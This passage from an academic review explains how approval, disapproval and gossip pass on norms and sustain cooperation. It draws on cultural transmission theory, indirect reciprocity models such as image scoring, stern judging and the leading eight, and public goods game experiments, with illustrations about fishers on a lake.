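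An earlier model does address harmful behaviour. In *Cultural transmission and the capacity to approve or disapprove of offspring's behaviour*, Castro and Toro compared genotypes that differed in whether they could imitate and whether they could assess their offspring's behaviour. When the learned behaviour was useful, individuals with both abilities did best and those who could only learn for themselves did worst. When it was harmful, individuals with both abilities could do worst, and those who could assess but not imitate did best.

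Both results have the same cause. Approval and disapproval make children more like their parents, so useful and harmful habits alike stay in the families that have them. This resemblance also helps natural selection act on habits. If the children of people with a harmful habit nearly always have it too, selection removes it faster than if habits were scattered at random. That is why assessors sometimes did better than ordinary imitators, and even individual learners, when the behaviour was harmful.

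Outside the model, a good lesson can become a bad one when the environment changes. Suppose Marta's grandparents praised children for fishing in the reeds, which was sensible until the other spawning grounds silted up. If families keep praising it, their children will go on catching the fish that should be breeding. Castro and colleagues point out that adults can reconsider what they learned if the results disappoint them. But someone who has always fished in the reeds may not connect this with a poor catch several years later. Approval is most useful when people can't easily see the results of what they do, but that also makes them slowest to notice when the approval is mistaken. Approval can sustain arbitrary customs in the same way, such as wearing earrings, an example Castro and colleagues give.

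Their claim that this kind of teaching is uniquely human rests partly on observations of other primates. Young vervet monkeys make many mistakes when they begin to give alarm calls, yet researchers who watched them extensively never saw adults encourage the right calls or correct the wrong ones. Chimpanzees react to behaviour that affects them directly, but parents do not seem to object to something because it is bad for their young. This evidence is consistent with the theory, but it does not show that approval and disapproval set human culture apart, since our ancestors also became better at imitation and at understanding one another's intentions.

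### Passing on values as well as actions

When Ines hears that Jonas praised Marta, she might learn that throwing fish back is a good way to become popular, or she might come to care about the fish. Rigoli and Lennon (2025), in *Cultural Incentive Learning*, argue that research on culture has neglected the second kind of learning. They distinguish what a person believes an action will lead to from how much the person values the result. If a child thinks opening the fridge leads to chocolate with probability 0.9, and chocolate is worth 10 to her, opening the fridge is worth 9. Someone could change her behaviour by telling her the fridge is empty, or by putting her off chocolate.

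Something that was once neutral can become valuable in itself. One explanation is conditioned reinforcement, also called secondary reinforcement, by which infants may learn to value a smile. In an experiment that Rigoli and Lennon describe, rats learned that a visual cue came before sugar. The researchers then gave them sugar together with a chemical that made them ill, so that they no longer wanted sugar. The rats still pressed a lever to see the cue, which suggests that they had come to value the cue itself.

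People can also learn this way by watching. In another experiment, one group of children saw a visual cue followed by a reward when they did the right thing, and a second group only watched this happen to others. Both groups were later more likely than a control group to do something that produced the cue, even when no reward followed. Rigoli and Lennon suggest that tales, myths and rumours can teach people in a community the same way. A story about a fisher whose neighbours shunned him for greed could make Ines dislike greed, although she has never been shunned herself.

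People also adopt the goals they see others pursuing. Children aged three to five did no better on a task when they received a plastic disc for each correct answer. After they watched other children receive discs, without seeing what those children had done to earn them, the discs improved their performance. They had seen no action to copy, so they must have learned something about the discs.

The rats provide the clearest evidence that something has become an end in itself, because the researchers had spoiled the sugar first. The experiments with children, as Rigoli and Lennon describe them, have no comparable step, so a child might have worked for a disc because she thought she could exchange it for a toy. Rigoli and Lennon acknowledge the same uncertainty about everyday imitation, where someone who copies a prestigious person's haircut may like the haircut or may only want the prestige.

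They use the distinction to explain why values change over time. In medieval France, a serf who disobeyed his lord could expect punishment, and after enough punishments, his own or other people's, he might come to value obedience for its own sake. Serfs probably also copied one another, which would help preserve that value. When the Black Death killed about a third of Europe's population, the surviving peasants could bargain for better terms. Some historians cite the peasants' frequent revolts as evidence that they then came to want freedom. The illustration is plausible, but a revolt doesn't show whether the rebels wanted freedom for its own sake or for the better living that came with it.

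In Castro and Toro's theory, children also learn values, but the judge has a larger role because a parent tells the child whether an act is good. In Rigoli and Lennon's account, an observer can pick up a value from what happens to other people or from what they seem to want, even if nobody passes judgement.

### Learning norms without a special instinct

Some researchers think people are born with mental mechanisms for learning norms. In the best-known version, by Sripada and Stich, one part of the mind detects that a norm exists and works out its content, and another stores it and makes the person want to obey it and punish anyone who doesn't. As evidence, they note that every society has norms, that norms matter a great deal, that children follow them early, and that people often obey them when they have nothing to gain.

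Heyes accepts most of these observations but argues that they do not show that the machinery is inborn. Societies may have similar norms because they face similar problems. Reading is also important in many societies, but it is too recent to have its own inborn mechanism. Early development would be good evidence only if children followed norms before they had enough opportunity to learn them, and adults give them plenty, often by accident. For example, when Western parents discuss a picture book with their children, they mention fairness more often in explaining why people should help members of their own group than when the story is about outsiders.

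Learning can also explain why people obey norms when nobody is rewarding them. Heyes gives the example of a Victorian child who has to stand up whenever an adult enters the room. At first she does it for the smiles and attention. After many repetitions, the feeling of standing up in that setting becomes rewarding in itself, or it becomes a habit she would find hard to break.

Heyes argues that young children learn norms with the same processes they use to learn everything else. A child who watches another child give away a toy and get a hug can learn to give, just as she can learn to reach by watching someone reach for a toy and get it. Brain studies support the comparison, since hearing that others agree with one's opinion of a face or a piece of music activates the same reward system as food or money. Explicit ideas about what people ought to do come later, and Heyes thinks children build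 these from general reasoning and an understanding of other minds, largely by listening to how others talk about conduct. Gossip, as part of that talk, teaches children particular norms and helps teach them what a norm is.

If Heyes is right, a bystander can learn from a judgement long before she understands that it is a judgement. A toddler who sees someone hugged for an act would not need to ask which feature of the act earned the hug, or whether the person giving it was biased. She might just come to like whatever she has seen go with hugs. The reasoning in the example of Tomas and Petra would then describe older children and adults better than toddlers. Artificial agents that learn norms from public sanctions can offer a further test of how much general learning can do.

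Heyes's account also makes Castro and Toro's teaching parent less necessary, since parents can pass on their attitudes without meaning to teach. Researchers also disagree about how to interpret an experiment by Schmidt and colleagues. Three-year-olds watched an adult use an object in a certain way, and had time to try it themselves. When a puppet then used it differently, some of them objected. Schmidt and colleagues took this as a sign that the children had inferred a norm from what the adult did. Castro and Toro think the children were trying to correct a bad copy, as a parent would. On Heyes's account, unfamiliar behaviour may simply have bothered them. All three interpretations predict that children will object, so the objection alone doesn't show which is right.

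Researchers also disagree about animals. Rigoli and Lennon find no evidence that other species learn to value something by seeing it bring someone else a reward, while Heyes cites experiments in which rats and birds learned from watching others. These may be different abilities, since an animal can learn which action gets food without coming to value anything new. Heyes offers her theory as a framework for testing such questions and does not claim to have settled them.

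Her strongest evidence against a separate norm instinct is that people confuse what is common with what is right. When children aged 4 to 13 heard that a group listened to one kind of music, they disapproved of a member who listened to another, and said things like "that's not allowed". In another experiment, adults saw imaginary hunting tools called stagnars in different lengths, each with a rating of how well it worked. Their idea of a normal length combined the lengths they had seen most often with the lengths rated best.

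Ines may make the same mistake. If Jonas complains to her that everybody keeps their small fish these days, she learns that he disapproves, but also that the practice is common. She may conclude that it can't be all that bad.

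## Rules that turn judgements into reputations

Jonas's praise of Marta is a single judgement, but over a season Ines will hear about dozens of acts by people around the lake and have to decide which of them to help. Theorists predict her choices by combining an assessment rule for judging those acts with an action rule for choosing whom to help. Both rules matter to Marta, because a good reputation helps her only if other people act on it.

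### When a good reputation repays the cost of helping

In the donation game with *b* = 5 and *c* = 1, helping benefits a selfish donor if it raises her chance of receiving help later by more than *c*/*b*, or one in five. Two theoretical results explain how helping might raise that chance, and both give the same ratio.

Zhu and colleagues analyse a game that never ends, in which each player is donor in one round and recipient in the next, always with a new partner. Suppose that all records are public, and that everyone helps partners who have never refused and refuses the rest. Marta is the donor this round. If she always helps, she gets −1 now, 5 in the next round, −1 in the round after that, and so on. With a discount factor of *γ* per round, her total is

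−1 + 5*γ* − *γ*² + 5*γ*³ − … = (5*γ* − 1) / (1 − *γ*²).

If she refuses, she gets 0 now and nobody ever helps her again, so her total is 0. Helping is at least as good when 5*γ* ≥ 1, which means *γ* ≥ 0.2. For any cost *c* and benefit *b*, the condition is *γ* ≥ *c*/*b*.

This depends on the game having no known last round. In a last round, a donor has no future help to lose, so she refuses. Everyone can foresee this, so the donor in the round before has nothing to lose either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. News of each act also has to spread, but Zhu and colleagues show that it is enough for recipients to announce publicly how donors treated them, provided they tell the truth, which people do not always do. Even then, universal refusal remains a possible outcome, because a good record is worthless if nobody rewards it.

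Nowak and Sigmund derived the other condition from a simplified form of image scoring with only two scores. A player's score is good if she helped the last time she was a donor, and bad if she refused. The population contains defectors, who never help, and discriminators, who refuse partners they know to be bad and help everyone else. A discriminator knows a given partner's score with probability *q*.

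Among discriminators, a player with a good score always receives help, while one with a bad score receives it only if the donor doesn't know her record, which has probability 1 − *q*. Helping therefore raises the chance of receiving help next time by *q*, so a player gains from helping if *q* is above 0.2, or in general if *q* > *c*/*b*.

The game has to last long enough for a good score to be useful, even though the players here are not impatient. The average number of rounds must exceed (*bq* + *c*)/(*bq* − *c*). This threshold is 1.5 rounds if everyone knows everyone's record, and 9 if they know it only a quarter of the time. There must also be enough discriminators at the start, or defectors will take over.

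It is harder to know people's records in larger groups. When Nowak and Sigmund simulated a version of their model in which about ten onlookers saw each act, cooperative strategies made up an average of 90% of a population of 20, 47% of a population of 50 and 18% of a population of 100.

### Four assessment rules

Image scoring looks only at what the donor did, which makes it a first-order rule. Second-order rules also consider who the recipient was. The table compares image scoring, in its two-score form, with three second-order rules:

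| Rule | Helps a good recipient | Refuses a good recipient | Helps a bad recipient | Refuses a bad recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | Good | Bad | Good | Bad |
| Simple standing | Good | Bad | Good | Good |
| Stern judging | Good | Bad | Bad | Good |
| Shunning | Good | Bad | Bad | Bad |

Under all four rules, a donor earns a good reputation by helping a good recipient and a bad reputation by refusing. The rules differ only in whether a donor can earn a good reputation by helping a bad recipient, and whether she can earn one by refusing to help such a recipient.

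### Refusing to help a defector

Suppose Viktor never helps anyone, and Marta refuses to help him because she knows this. Her refusal is a sanction that the others ought to welcome, but under image scoring she gets a bad score for it. Ines sees Marta's score but not the reason for it, so she refuses to help Marta and gets a bad score too.

Marta could avoid this by helping Viktor. She would lose 1 point but keep a reputation that may soon bring her 5, so a selfish donor would often help. But if everyone reasons this way, Viktor keeps getting help and has no reason to change. Nowak and Sigmund themselves noted that a discriminator lowers her own score when she refuses low scorers. The alternating game has the same weakness. If refusing a known defector counted against a donor, she would rather help him, and defectors would go unpunished.

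The damage doesn't require a Viktor, because mistakes are enough. Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase (2025), in *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise*, give an equation for how the share of people in good standing changes over time. Suppose everyone helps good recipients and refuses bad ones, everyone shares the same records, and 2% of verdicts are wrong. Under image scoring, a donor who meets a good recipient helps and becomes good, while a donor who meets a bad one refuses and becomes bad. Mistakes aside, she simply takes on the recipient's standing. If a share *h* of people are good now, the share after everyone has acted once will be

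0.98*h* + 0.02(1 − *h*).

This stays constant only when *h* is one half. If everyone starts out good, a quarter will be bad after about 17 turns each as donor, and that share will keep rising towards half. Rarer mistakes slow the decline but do not change where it ends. Shunning gives exactly the same result. Simple standing and stern judging both approve of donors who refuse bad recipients, so under either rule 98% of people are in good standing.

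These two rules differ in how they treat a donor who helps Viktor anyway. She keeps her good name under simple standing, although she gave up a point and gained nothing by it, but gets a bad name under stern judging. The stricter rule may be justified because unconditional helpers can do harm. In Nowak and Sigmund's simulations, they did as well as discriminators when there were no defectors, so their numbers could grow by chance. Defectors then spread by exploiting them, until discriminators drove the defectors out and the cycle began again.

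### The leading eight

An assessment rule can also consider the donor's own standing before she acted, which makes it third-order. The mathematical biologists Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa examined every rule of this kind. The donor is good or bad, the recipient is good or bad, and the donor helps or refuses, so there are eight cases to judge and 2⁸ = 256 possible assessment rules. Each can go with any of 16 action rules, which makes 4,096 combinations. Ohtsuki and Iwasa found that only eight assessment rules, now called the leading eight, could keep cooperation high and stable when people sometimes make mistakes.

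Glynatsi and colleagues describe four principles that the leading eight share:

- Good donors help good recipients and stay good by doing so.
- A donor who refuses a good recipient becomes bad.
- A good donor can refuse a bad recipient and remain good.
- A bad donor can become good again by helping a good recipient.

Together, these settle five of the eight cases. The other three are a good donor who helps a bad recipient, a bad donor who helps a bad recipient, and a bad donor who refuses to help a bad recipient. Each can be judged good or bad, which gives 2³ = 8 rules. These include simple standing and stern judging, the only two that ignore the donor's previous standing. Image scoring and shunning are excluded because they punish justified refusal. According to Lin and colleagues, who trained a learning agent to deal with populations that use simple standing or stern judging, higher-order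 rules add very little further cooperation.

Ohtsuki and Iwasa proved that the leading eight are evolutionarily stable. In a population where everyone follows one of them, a rare newcomer who acts differently earns less than everyone else. As mistakes become rarer, the rate of cooperation approaches 100%. The proof assumes a very large population in which everyone always has the same opinion of each person. It also assumes that a newcomer can choose whom to help but cannot change how the group judges people.

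Glynatsi and colleagues extended the theory to mistakes of any frequency by calculating how much a good reputation is worth in the long run. Under simple standing or stern judging, their formula gives a value of exactly *b*, the benefit of one act of help. This makes sense because a reputation lasts until its owner is next a donor, and on average she will be a recipient once before then. If a share *μ* of verdicts are wrong, helping a good recipient raises the chance of a good verdict from *μ* to 1 − *μ*. Helping therefore pays when

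(1 − 2*μ*)*b* > *c*.

With *b* = 5 and *c* = 1, this holds as long as fewer than 40% of verdicts are wrong. The ratio *c*/*b* appears again, here as the minimum reliability that judgements need.

The same method also works for rules with probabilistic verdicts, and for games in which players can give up some of their own payoff to punish one another. It also revealed a class of rules under which all newcomers earn the same amount, whatever their strategy. Glynatsi and colleagues consider human behaviour largely consistent with the four principles, although the evidence is mixed on whether people accept justified punishment as justified.

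### When judges disagree

So far everyone has shared a single set of records. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* compares this assumption to having a central authority that assigns reputations for the whole population to adopt. On the lake, people form their own opinions. Suppose Jonas and Ines both use stern judging, they keep separate records, and everyone starts out good. Then Jonas makes one mistake:

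| Round | What happens | Jonas's verdict | Ines's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Marta helps Petra, but Jonas thinks he saw her refuse | Marta is bad | Marta is good |
| 2 | Jonas refuses Marta | Jonas is good, because he refused a bad person | Jonas is bad, because he refused a good person |
| 3 | Ines refuses Jonas | Ines is bad, because she refused a good person | Ines is good, because she refused a bad person |

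After the first round, Ines and Jonas both see everything correctly and apply the rule without bias, yet they end up condemning each other. Anyone else who saw Marta help Petra will agree with Ines. If they also refuse Jonas, he will condemn them too.

The same three rounds would go equally badly under simple standing, since every later act is a refusal. The two rules differ when someone helps a person whose standing is in dispute. If Tomas helps Marta, Jonas condemns him and Ines approves of him under stern judging, so they now disagree about a second person. Under simple standing, they both approve of him. Only refusals to help a disputed person start new disputes under simple standing, while any act towards that person does under stern judging.

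Jonas misread what Marta did, but he could instead have seen it correctly and remembered the wrong verdict. *Response of social norms to individual differences in error-proneness* (2025) separates these two errors. The first doesn't affect the judgements of someone who thinks well of everybody regardless of what they do, but the second can. But when nearly everyone is in good standing, both errors have much the same effect on people who use one of the leading eight rules.

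Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information*, tested all of the leading eight with private records. In their simulations, 50 players chose among one of the eight rules, always helping and never helping, and they tended to copy players who earned more. The benefit was 5 and the cost 1. Bystanders saw each act 90% of the time, and anyone who saw it misread it 5% of the time. The table gives the three verdicts on which the rules differ and how much of the time players used each rule:

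| Rule | Good donor helps bad recipient | Bad donor helps bad recipient | Bad donor refuses bad recipient | Share of time in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing | Good | Good | Bad | 30.0% |
| Consistent standing | Bad | Good | Bad | 89.1% |
| Simple standing | Good | Good | Good | 0.5% |
| Unnamed (L4) | Good | Bad | Good | 0.1% |
| Unnamed (L5) | Bad | Good | Good | 0.5% |
| Stern judging | Bad | Bad | Good | 0.0% |
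| Staying | Good | Bad | Bad | 24.4% |
| Judging | Bad | Bad | Bad | 50.0%, without cooperation |

Under all four rules that almost disappeared, a bad person who refuses to help another bad person is judged good. Defectors can therefore earn a good name by refusing each other, and this gets easier the more defectors there are. In a population split equally among defectors, unconditional helpers and people using one of these four rules, the rule's users thought well of 31% to 50% of defectors. The figure was highest under stern judging, where reputations ended up random.

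Only consistent standing did well, and even under that rule people helped in little more than 65% of encounters at best. Hilbe and colleagues found that a population using it always recovers from a single disagreement, but so slowly that new mistakes can accumulate in the meantime. In some cases, a newcomer whose rule differed from consistent standing in just one detail could also take over.

*Evolutionary stability of cooperation in indirect reciprocity under noisy and private assessment* (2023) also finds that stern judging fails, because its users can't tell cooperators from defectors, but it finds that simple standing can be stable with private records. This is compatible with the 0.5% in the table because the two studies tested different things. The 2023 paper tested whether a few newcomers can profit in a large population that already uses simple standing. Hilbe and colleagues followed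 small populations in which chance matters and defectors sometimes take over completely. After such a takeover, simple standing had great difficulty getting started again. It could therefore be a good rule for maintaining cooperation in a community but a poor one for restoring it.

### How much gossip restores agreement

People on a lake talk about one another, which could bring their opinions closer together. In *A mechanistic model of gossip, reputations, and cooperation*, Kawakatsu, Kessinger and Plotkin (2023) calculated how much gossip this would take. In their model, people watch one another, form private opinions and then gossip. In each round of gossip, everyone picks a random person and adopts that person's opinion of whoever they are discussing. If *τ* is the number of rounds divided by the number of people, a fraction e^(−*τ*) of the disagreements remains after gossip.

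In this model, gossip supports cooperation by making people agree, even if the opinion they share is false. Each listener adopts a random person's opinion, which does not make anyone better informed. If 70% of people think well of Marta before the gossip, on average 70% still will afterwards, but two people chosen at random are more likely to agree about her.

Kawakatsu and colleagues concentrate on stern judging, which suffers badly from disagreement. Let *k* be *b*/*c*, *m* the rate of mistakes in judging, and *s* the rate at which people who mean to help fail to do so. If everyone shares the same records, discriminators can hold out against defectors when *k* is above *k*₀ = 1/((1 − 2*m*)(1 − *s*)). With private records, they also need *τ* to be above

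ln[(2 − *k*/(*k* − 1/(2(1 − *m*)))) × *k*/(*k* − *k*₀)].

With *k* = 5 and both error rates at 2%, the minimum is about 0.12. In a group of 100, that means 12 rounds of gossip after each round of observation, which is enough to settle about 11% of disagreements. People need to gossip more when helping is less valuable, and with *k* = 2 the minimum rises to about 0.34.

This keeps discriminators from losing to defectors, but it doesn't produce much cooperation. Solving the model's equations for a population made up entirely of discriminators, with *k* = 5, gives these results:

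| Amount of gossip (*τ*) | Disagreements settled | Opinions that are favourable | Can discriminators resist defectors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 50% | No |
| 0.12 | 11% | 56% | Barely |
| 0.4 | 33% | 70% | Yes |
| 1 | 63% | 90% | Yes |
| Unlimited | 100% | 96% | Yes |

Discriminators help only people they think well of, so the third column also shows roughly how often they help. Without gossip, half of all opinions are favourable, and a lone defector would be as well regarded as everyone else, so a donor gains nothing by helping. At the minimum, a good deed improves a donor's prospects just enough to make up for what the donor gives up, but people still refuse to help each other almost half the time. Defection also remains stable at every level of gossip, so more gossip won't make a community cooperate if it starts with too many defectors.

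People could instead consult one well-known person, such as the harbour master. Kawakatsu and colleagues show that if everyone consults the same source with probability *Q*, the effect is mathematically equivalent to gossip between peers with *τ* = −ln(1 − *Q*²). The minimum *τ* of 0.12 corresponds to consulting the harbour master about a third of the time, and *τ* = 1 to about 80% of the time.

Gossip can also distort what it passes on. If people mishear "good" as "bad" as often as the reverse, they need more gossip to reach the same agreement, and even unlimited gossip no longer works as well as shared records. Errors biased towards praise help cooperation, while a slight bias towards blame harms it. But when errors are frequent, a strong bias towards blame can help, because it at least gets people to agree.

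### Graded reputations and divided groups

Another way to limit the damage from mistakes is to score people on a scale instead of sorting them into good and bad. If Jonas rates people from 0 to 5 and helps anyone with at least 3, one misread act might lower Marta from 5 to 4. He would still help her, and Ines would have no reason to condemn him. Schmid, Ekbatani and colleagues argue in *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* (2023) that finer scores can keep cooperation stable when information is imperfect.

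Grading has a drawback if it makes people react only weakly, since a judge who barely reacts to Marta's mistakes will also barely react to Viktor's refusals. *Local stability of cooperation in a continuous model of indirect reciprocity* lets both reputations and the amount of help vary smoothly. Cooperation needs a higher benefit-to-cost ratio to be stable when judges barely adjust their opinions after seeing an act, or when donors barely adjust their help to the recipient's reputation.

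The continuous model also limits how far Nowak and Sigmund's condition applies. In their model, how often people know a partner's record is crucial. In the continuous model, seeing fewer acts mainly makes opinions settle more slowly, without changing where they end up. A likely reason is that Nowak and Sigmund's discriminators treat anyone they know nothing about as good, which lets defectors escape, whereas a judge who misses one act can keep her earlier opinion. Some of the leading eight also recover from a disagreement faster than others. In the continuous model, this difference comes from how they judge a good donor who helps a bad recipient, the judgement that divided Jonas and Ines over Tomas.

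Opinions may also differ more between groups than within them. *Indirect Reciprocity with Environmental Feedback* (2026) gives each group its own view of every other group's members, and calculates a strategy's overall reputation by averaging these views, weighted by group size. On the lake, people on the near shore might think well of Marta while those on the far shore think badly of her. Gossip that stays on one shore would then make neighbours agree with each other without reducing the disagreement between the shores.

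Real social networks often look like this, with people on good terms within their group and on bad terms with outsiders. *Response of social norms to individual differences in error-proneness* cites this as a hint that judging, the strictest of the leading eight, may have some evolutionary advantage. Judging persisted half the time in Hilbe and colleagues' simulations, but everyone who used it came to think badly of everyone else, and nobody helped anyone.

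## Gossip among people: deterring the actor, choosing partners and teaching listeners

Suppose Jonas tells Ines that Viktor has been keeping his undersized fish. Viktor might have thrown them back if he had expected Jonas to talk (deterrence), and Ines may now refuse to lend Viktor a net (partner choice). If she has undersized fish too, she may also learn that people here disapprove of keeping them (teaching). Each of these effects can increase cooperation, so an experiment in which people cooperate more when they can gossip does not by itself show which effect is responsible.

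Molho and Wu (2021) point out in *Direct Punishment and Indirect Reputation-Based Tactics to Intervene Against Offenses* that gossip is a poor way to correct a particular offender. Viktor knows what he did wrong if Jonas shouts at him across the mooring, but he has to guess if people merely become cooler towards him. Molho and Wu think gossip is better suited to choosing partners, deterring potential offenders in general and communicating norms.

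### Gossip as cultural learning

Baumeister, Zhang and Vohs (2004), in *Gossip as Cultural Learning*, make the strongest claim for teaching, arguing that people learn how to live in their society largely through stories about others. Children rarely see another child run over, for example, and an abstract warning about playing in the street may not impress them, so parents tell them about a child who was hit by a car. Parents don't tell this story to harm the injured child's reputation. De Backer and Gurven, in *Whispering Down the Lane*, also treat gossip as a way of passing on experience, and offer a formal model of it.

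Baumeister and colleagues expect most gossip to be negative, because a story about someone obeying a rule may not reveal what the rule is. They also expect some positive gossip, which would make little sense if people gossiped only to hurt others.

Researchers asked 58 students to recall the most interesting gossip they had heard in the past week, month and year, and collected 172 stories. In 64% of cases, the students said they had learned something they could apply to their own lives. Of the 88 lessons the researchers could classify, 82 were general, such as "Don't cheat in school", and only six concerned a particular person. Strangers and celebrities featured in 15% of the stories, and the need to choose partners can't easily explain why listeners care about people they will never deal with.

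This is weak evidence that gossip changes behaviour. The researchers asked for lessons that students could apply to their own lives, which invites general maxims, and they did not check whether anyone followed the lessons. Many of the lessons also have little to do with norms. "Long distance relationships are difficult to manage" describes what tends to happen, not what people approve of. Likewise, listeners can learn from the story about the injured child that streets are dangerous without anyone judging the child.

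Baumeister and colleagues also describe a study that deals more directly with learning from judgement. Baxter and colleagues asked people about the rules they had learned for personal relationships, and found that 18% of the rules had come through gossip. One participant had learned not to date more than one man at a time after hearing people criticise a girl who did.

### The threat of talk

Most experiments on gossip use a public goods game, a social dilemma for a group. In Feinberg, Willer and Schultz's 2014 version, each of four anonymous players receives 10 points and decides how many to put into a common fund. The experimenters double the fund and divide it equally among the players. A player gets back only half a point for each point contributed, so a selfish player keeps everything. But if all four contribute everything, each ends up with 20 points, compared with 10 if nobody contributes.

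Grayson, Feinberg and colleagues (2025), in *Ironic effects of prosocial gossip in driving inaccurate social perceptions*, describe a game that 216 participants played for six rounds, each time with three new people. After a round, each player could write a note about one member of the group, which that person's next group would read before deciding how much to contribute. People contributed significantly more in this game than in one without notes. Readers of a note could not avoid the person it described, so the increase did not come from excluding free-riders. The obvious explanation is that the prospect of a bad note deterred free-riding, although players may also have learned from the notes what others expected of them.

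*Gossip Versus Punishment* compared such notes with fines. Its 265 online participants played four rounds of a similar game, with new partners each round. Some could send notes to other players' future partners, some could pay a point to take three points from another player, some could do both, and a control group could do neither. Compared with the control group, the option to gossip raised contributions by 0.38 standard deviations and the option to punish by 0.17. People contributed an average of 7.4 points per round in the two conditions that allowed gossip and 6.4 in the two that did not, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.051).

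The difference in earnings was clearer. People who could gossip earned about 64 points over the four rounds, compared with 56 for those who could not. People who could punish earned 55, compared with 65 for those who could not. Part of the reason is that notes were free, whereas every fine reduced the earnings of both the punisher and the target. The result would be less favourable to gossip if gossiping were expensive or risky.

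Simpson, Willer and Harrell (2017), in *The Enforcement of Moral Boundaries Promotes Cooperation and Prosocial Behavior in Groups*, tested open judgement rather than gossip. Between rounds of a public goods game, members of some groups could rate one another from "very immoral" to "very moral", and everyone in the group, including the person rated, saw the ratings. These groups cooperated more than groups that could not sanction anyone, and about as much as groups whose members could use costly fines and rewards.

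In Scientific American's *Are Moral Judgments Good or Bad Things?*, the researchers report that the groups with ratings contributed more even in the first round, before anyone had been rated. This is the clearest evidence that people behave better when they only expect to be judged. But players may have learned that giving was a moral matter from the rating scale itself, which ran from "very immoral" to "very moral".

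Both experiments also measured behaviour after the judging stopped. In *Gossip Versus Punishment*, participants then played a trust game with new partners and no chance to gossip. In this game, an investor can send up to 10 points to a responder, the experimenters triple the amount, and the responder decides how much to return. Investors who had previously been able to gossip sent 7.9 points on average, compared with 6.4 for the others. Responders who had been able to gossip returned 40% of what they received, compared with 32% for the others. At those rates, an investor who sent all 10 points would get back 12 from a responder who had been able to gossip and slightly less than 10 from one who had not.

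The threat of gossip can't easily explain this, because that threat was gone by then. Participants may have learned a norm from notes like the one that described a player who gave half as "Probably kind of a jerk". But they may also have become more trusting because others had treated them well, or they may have just carried on as before. Members of Simpson and colleagues' judgement groups were also more generous, trusting and trustworthy afterwards than members of any other group. But they were dealing with people from their own group, so they may have been repaying earlier generosity.

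### Choosing partners

When Feinberg, Willer and Schultz also let players use gossip to choose whom to play with, contributions rose over the rounds instead of falling. According to Grayson and colleagues, contributions eventually reached more than four times the level in the standard game. The ratio is probably so large partly because contributions in the standard game tend to shrink over time. The increase combines partner choice with deterrence, since excluding selfish players raises the average contribution of those who remain and gives selfish players a stronger reason to change.

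Looking at what people do after hearing gossip about someone makes it easier to isolate the listener's response. *Gossip Versus Punishment* cites an experiment by Sommerfeld and colleagues (2007) in which people adjusted their cooperation with others according to the gossip they heard about them. Dores Cruz and colleagues looked for the same response in daily life. For ten days, they sent 309 Dutch adults four text messages a day, asking whether they had recently told or heard something about an absent person. The participants reported 5,284 cases of gossip, of which 36% were negative, 33% positive and the rest neutral.

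Before the ten days began, participants had rated their relationships with 15 people they often saw, so the researchers could examine 335 cases in which a participant heard gossip relevant to whether one of these people could be trusted. The more trustworthy the gossip made the person seem, the more the listener valued the relationship afterwards, even after accounting for the earlier rating. Listeners were also more willing to help people described as trustworthy and less inclined to avoid them.

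Partner choice and indirect reciprocity both predict this result, but the study measured intentions, not behaviour, and it was not an experiment. Something else, such as a quarrel, may have changed the listener's opinion between the first rating and the gossip. The study also provides little evidence about teaching, because the researchers asked how listeners would treat the person they had heard about, not whether they changed their own conduct. Only 15% of the reports concerned someone breaking a norm, though that still leaves plenty of gossip from which a listener could learn what is forbidden.

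### What listeners learn about people they cannot see

Jolly and Chang (2021), in *Gossip drives vicarious learning and facilitates social connection*, tested whether information travels through conversation. Their 954 participants played ten rounds of a public goods game in groups of six, arranged in a ring. In some games, each player could see only what her two neighbours contributed. Some players could also exchange private messages with the person opposite.

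If we number the players 1 to 6 around the ring, player 1 sees players 2 and 6 and writes to player 4, who sees players 3 and 5. Player 1 can therefore learn about player 3 in particular only from player 4. Players could write about anything, and 22% of messages concerned other people's behaviour, compared with 15% when everyone could see everyone.

When players could write to each other, the contributions of people they could not see had more influence on what they gave next. For every ten points player 3 contributed, player 1 gave about one point more in the next round than she would have without messages. Player 4 may simply have reacted to player 3 and persuaded player 1 to do the same. But player 1's liking for player 3 also matched player 3's contributions much more closely when messages were possible, which suggests that people were passing on information about individuals.

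Players learned how others were behaving, which is different from learning how one ought to behave. Jolly and Chang suggest that players who discussed others were also working out what was acceptable, but the messages changed topic too often for the researchers to link particular remarks to later contributions. Information about unseen players also does not explain the whole benefit of talking. Groups that could exchange messages contributed about a fifth more on average, and the gain was not significantly larger when some players' contributions were hidden. Pairs who wrote to each other also came to like each other, so friendliness may have made them more generous.

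Grayson and colleagues came closest to testing whether gossip teaches listeners how to behave. They first examined 183 notes from the opening round of Feinberg, Willer and Schultz's game. Of these, 117 were negative, 42 positive and 24 neutral, although only 21 of the 216 players had contributed nothing and 56 had contributed everything. In 18 of the 19 groups with a free-rider, every note was about a free-rider.

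This makes sense as a warning, but it gives outsiders an inaccurate picture of the group. In one group, players contributed 7, 8, 5 and 0 points, an average of 5. Three of the four notes were about the player who gave nothing, and the other was about the player who gave 8. A reader who took the notes to be about four different people would think the average was 2.

The researchers then recruited new participants and analysed data from 733 of them. Some read the four notes from one of the earlier groups, some saw that group's actual contributions, and some saw nothing. All of them estimated how much the earlier players had given, then played a round with new people and no gossip. Those who read the notes gave estimates about 21% lower than people who saw the contributions did, a difference of half a standard deviation. But they did not expect significantly less from their own partners, and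 they contributed about the same as everyone else.

The average may hide a split. People who had read gossip were more likely than those who had seen the numbers to contribute everything, but also more likely to contribute nothing. One explanation is that the notes taught some readers that many people are selfish, which might lead them to keep their points, and taught others that selfish people are despised, which might lead them to give everything. The split is only suggestive, because Grayson and colleagues had not predicted it and the evidence that more people gave nothing was borderline.

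The experiments support deterrence best. Jolly and Chang show that listeners learn about particular people, but the evidence that gossip teaches norms that guide listeners' own conduct is still mostly indirect. That evidence consists of what students in Baumeister and colleagues' study said they had learned and the cooperation that persisted in *Gossip Versus Punishment*. Grayson and colleagues' readers changed their beliefs but not their average behaviour, although a few notes about strangers teach little compared with years of talk among neighbours.

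### Why gossipers might tell the truth

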